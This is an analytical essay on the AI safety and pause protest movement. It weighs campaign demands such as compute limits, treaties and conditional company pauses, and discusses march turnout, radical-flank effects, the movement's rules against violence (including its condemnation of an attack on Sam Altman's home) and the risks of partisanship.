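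The table applies these tests to a group that campaigns to prevent humans losing control of AI but has also recruited people concerned about AI's effects on jobs, art and the environment.

| Demand | Can someone grant it? | Is progress visible? | Does it survive technical change? | Does it follow from members' motives? | Would it reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training above 10^25 operations | Yes, a legislature | Partly: laws are public, training runs usually aren't | No | Partly | Less each year |
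| A pause by treaty | Only governments acting together | Yes | Mostly | Yes for those who fear catastrophe, partly for others | Yes, while governments enforce it |
| Companies pause if all the others do | Each can promise, none can deliver alone | Promises are visible, compliance less so | Mostly | Partly | Only if every major company joins |
| No data centres in one area | Yes, a local or state government | Yes | Yes | Yes for neighbours and environmentalists | Very little |
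| A transparency law | Yes, a legislature | Yes | If legislators update it | Weakly | Indirectly |

A fixed training threshold fails the third test because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount each year. After three years, a company could stay just under the limit of 10^25 operations and train a model that would once have needed 27 times as many. A legislature could lower the limit every year, but campaigners would have to win support for it each time. PauseAI reports that after its conference in Brussels, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, suggested restricting development beyond certain capabilities instead. A capability limit would stay effective for longer, although regulators would need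 tests that companies couldn't easily game.

A treaty faces the same difficulty, because negotiators have to define what countries must stop doing. If they write a specific number of operations into the text, it will become outdated, as it would in a statute. A treaty could instead let a standing body revise the limits, which is why "mostly" appears in the table. PauseAI wants such a body for enforcement.

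The treaty's bigger problem is the first test. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Xi Jinping reportedly called one proposal for it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That proposal, from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, would start with independent evaluators inside AI companies, then move to coordination within the democratic world, and only then seek a wider agreement that included China. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says it also includes strict limits on chip exports. China's reaction to that plan is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a treaty that bound both countries equally, but Trump's rejection of a slowdown is a more serious obstacle.

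Britain offers campaigners a more promising but risky opening. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on, and includes a promise to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Under the guardrails, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks, independent experts would check their work, and the public could be confident that AI was a force for good. None limits how capable a model may be. If governments signed the compact, PauseAI's supporters would see progress towards an international agreement, but leaders could claim credit for AI safety without pausing anything, much as Congress did with the nuclear freeze.

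#### A pause that waits for everyone

Stop the AI Race, a group led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, directs its demand at companies. According to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), the group wants the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory in the world "credibly does the same". This demand is modest because no company would have to stop alone.

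The strength of the promise depends on what "the same" means. If it means pausing, every company could keep its promise without pausing, because each would be waiting for the others to stop. If it means making the commitment, the last company to commit would trigger a pause for everyone. The second version is much stronger, and campaigners could ask for it explicitly. Even then, one company that didn't commit would release all the others. If there were eight major laboratories and each had an 80% chance of committing, independently of the rest, the chance of all eight committing would be only about 17%. In practice, each promise would probably make the next one easier.

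The heads of several laboratories have moved towards this position without fully adopting it. When a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January about a collective pause, he answered "I think so". In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow its improvement of AI capabilities, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. But Amodei also wrote that progress would "still seem fast", so he was not proposing a pause. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while it tries to set an example of responsible practice.

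Companies can also pass the demand on to someone else. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an OpenAI report saying that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. The White House is refusing, so everyone who could grant part of the demand can point to someone else who hasn't.

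Stop the AI Race has responded by making more demands of more people. In July its website still listed a single demand, though Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports that it also wanted an international agreement that covered China and left existing systems in use. By September its marchers were calling for a global treaty, an "AI state of emergency" in San Francisco and resignations by employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). These demands don't conflict, and there was no reported split over them. This is weak evidence against Leicht's claim that movements can't change course, because a group this small has few members to lose.

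#### Demands that lawmakers can grant now

A local ban on data centres does well on every test except the last, because companies can build elsewhere. A ban wide enough to slow AI development would have to cover much more than one local area, so different officials would have to approve it.

A transparency law is also achievable, and California has already passed one, SB 53. Its definition of a frontier model, one trained with more than 10^26 operations, could become outdated as the technology changes, though the law requires a state department to review it every year from 2027. Few people would march for a transparency law, and its effect on risk is indirect. Publishing a safety plan makes a company safer only if the company follows the plan, or if regulators, customers or employees react when it doesn't.

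The demands that a single legislature can grant thus tend to do the least to prevent a loss of control. Campaigners can get around this by starting with a request that makes a later one easier to grant. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which more than 1,200 employees had signed according to Fortune (2026), asked only for the tools to slow AI development. A government could help build them without accepting a pause, and inspectors would need many of the same tools to enforce a treaty. But a group that does this has to tell its members plainly that the tools are not a pause, or members may stop campaigning once the government funds them.

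### The London marches and what followed

PauseAI tried a mixed coalition at its London march in February 2026, which it organised with Pull the Plug, a group only a few months old. Pull the Plug's founders were Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped to start Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts peak attendance at about 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly at the end. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen people.

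The coalition reached people whom AI safety groups seldom meet. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was widely reported that week, but the marchers Transformer's reporter asked about it hadn't been following it. One picture-book artist had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything".

 Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple, gave a speech about corporate power that hardly touched on AI.

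In Charles Tilly's terms, the alliance gained numbers but lost some unity, and an onlooker would have struggled to say what the crowd wanted. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* says the marchers demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. But Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies, and many of the marchers were protesting about water or copyright.

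In the autumn the two groups held separate marches two weeks apart. PauseAI UK's march on 21 November drew roughly 1,000 people, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026), although Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds". *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI called the march its largest rally to date, and it appears to be the largest AI safety protest anywhere so far. The three marchers Yeni Şafak interviewed all feared superintelligence or extinction.

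Pull the Plug held its March Against the Machines on 5 December. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reported hundreds of people and more than 30 partner organisations, including Amnesty International UK, Black Lives Matter UK and Extinction Rebellion. Campaigners against data centres came from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff, and a spokesman asked for "people-led regulation", according to News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Pull The Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but not extinction.

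If these counts are roughly right, a march with one demand and a frightening message drew at least as many people as one with 30 partners and a long list of present harms. This is surprising because extinction came last in the message tests. Perhaps the summer's incidents changed what people will march about, or a committed minority will march about extinction while a larger public prefers to sign petitions about data centres. Marching separately doesn't necessarily mean the groups had quarrelled, and it made both demands easier to understand.

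American protests have been smaller. Trazzi called his March 2026 protest in San Francisco, with nearly 200 people, the biggest AI safety protest in US history. His July march drew about 400 by Financial Express' count and just over 200 by Hindustan Times'. Only dozens came to a protest on 17 September, nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, so a surge of public attention doesn't reliably increase turnout. In Stockholm, several hundred people demonstrated against the speed of AI development, according to Omni's *Hundratals demonstrerar*.

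The most widespread American protest was the walkout of 20 October, which a new nonprofit called Irreplaceable organised across 50 cities and college campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. The organisers borrowed their slogan and some imagery from the nuclear freeze. They wanted a halt to new development until the public had more say over AI, a share in its economic benefits and stronger safety protections, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*.

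Local organisers adapted this freely. The Florida students concentrated on surveillance. In Colorado, an organiser quoted in Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* asked for a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports that the president of the Massachusetts teachers' union demanded "educators, not ed-tech". The coalition united behind the slogan for a day but could split over the conditions for ending the freeze. A government might offer the public a say and a share of the profits, and some partners could reasonably accept that before anyone had made AI safer.

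### When radicals help moderates

Larger movements have to consider the radical flank effect because they attract people who want to do more than march. Radicals can help moderates by drawing attention to the issue and making moderate demands look reasonable, or they can harm them by making everyone associated with the cause look dangerous.

Matthew Feinberg and colleagues found in experiments that extreme protest tactics reduced public support for a movement. In one experiment, participants read about an invented animal rights group, Free the Vulnerable, whose members either marched peacefully or, in two more extreme versions, used illegal tactics such as breaking into an animal testing facility. Average support for the group was 3.07 after the peaceful march and about 2.6 in each of the extreme versions. People also identified less with the more extreme protesters, which the researchers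 think explains the loss of support. They found similar results for protests by Black Lives Matter and against Donald Trump, among both liberals and conservatives. Activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they expected them to win popular support.

These experiments don't directly measure the radical flank effect, because people rated the group that broke the law rather than a moderate group alongside it. Someone can also dislike protesters and still agree with their cause. The Trump experiment did find some damage to the cause, but Trump already divided people sharply, whereas most people have milder views about AI.

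Social Change Lab thinks Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, had a positive effect. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group said its direct action had failed. But Rogers and her colleagues say it drew much more attention to home insulation, and she told Transformer that moderate groups then won real changes in policy. Energy prices were also rising steeply in Britain at the time, so insulation might have become a bigger issue anyway. Rogers accepts that the effect can be negative, particularly when protesters are violent.

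Leicht reads the research as showing that moderates benefit only if people see them as clearly separate from the radicals. He doubts that AI safety groups can achieve this, because they share funders and the public can barely tell them apart. Insulate Britain's radical tactics drew attention to a subject that few people had been discussing, but AI risk has had plenty of attention since September 2026. Such tactics would therefore help AI safety campaigners less, at the same risk to their reputation.

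### Rules on violence and lawbreaking

PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal. In its June appeal, it treats association with violence as a possible catastrophe for the movement. It plans to dissociate itself publicly from anyone who advocates violence and to refuse to work with them. PauseAI also presents its protests as a way to show how many supporters it has rather than as acts of defiance, so arrests would do little to help it.

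Other groups allow more confrontational tactics. Pull the Plug calls itself a "non-violent grassroots movement" in *Let People Control AI*, but it has disrupted an industry dinner, which would be hard to reconcile with PauseAI's approach. Holly Elmore removed two people from PauseAI US for wanting to break the law, and they founded Stop AI. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat purportedly made by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. Trazzi chose a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, which put pressure on the company without threatening anyone.

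Rules can cover speech too. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman and parted with him a little over two weeks later, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut AI development down.

The hardest test of campaigners' limits on tactics came on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence,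 intimidation and harassment".

The condemnation was quick and clear, but PauseAI complains that Acutus, the site with the invented reporters, used the attack to accuse AI safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism". Someone who posts 34 messages on an open server isn't a member in any useful sense, so PauseAI can't expel them from the organisation. It can moderate the server and decide in advance who will report a threat to the police.

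Transformer argues that a broad, well-organised movement would make such attacks less likely by giving angry people something better to do. It cites climate change, where decades of warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect. The argument is plausible but unproven. Many people outside the field cheered the attack online, and a group that recruits from a wider and angrier public will probably meet more people who feel that way, so it will need its rules more.

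### Staying out of party politics

Campaigners for a treaty have a practical reason to avoid becoming one party's cause. The US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote, or 67 senators if all are present, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. De Simone, who has seen climate change become a partisan issue in the United States, told Transformer that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs".

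PauseAI tries to choose language and partners that people across the mainstream political spectrum can accept. It describes AI as a threat to people's freedom that comes from a handful of companies caught in a race. Its conference at the European Parliament had speakers from four political families. In San Francisco, Hunter Glenn, an organiser of the September march, likewise said AI safety should be a bipartisan issue.

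Other groups keep left and right apart. Humans First has done this since its split, and Public First Action does it with its Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning super PACs. People may trust a campaigner who shares their politics, and neither side has to listen to the other's speeches. But the demands of separate groups can also diverge, as happened when Humans First turned towards data centres.

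A group's partners can make it look partisan even when its own language is careful. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, Schools Drop ICE and Blue Future among the walkout's partners, along with Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control, which describes itself as cross-party. A Republican senator who saw the list would probably conclude that freezing AI was a project of the left. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, had also introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

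Cross-party groups don't have to refuse every such invitation, since they need the members that progressive organisations bring. They could join on condition that each partner endorses only the shared demand, and put the same effort into events with churches, veterans' groups or conservative parents. If their conservative partners keep declining, that would be a sign, well before a Senate vote, that the pause was becoming a partisan demand.
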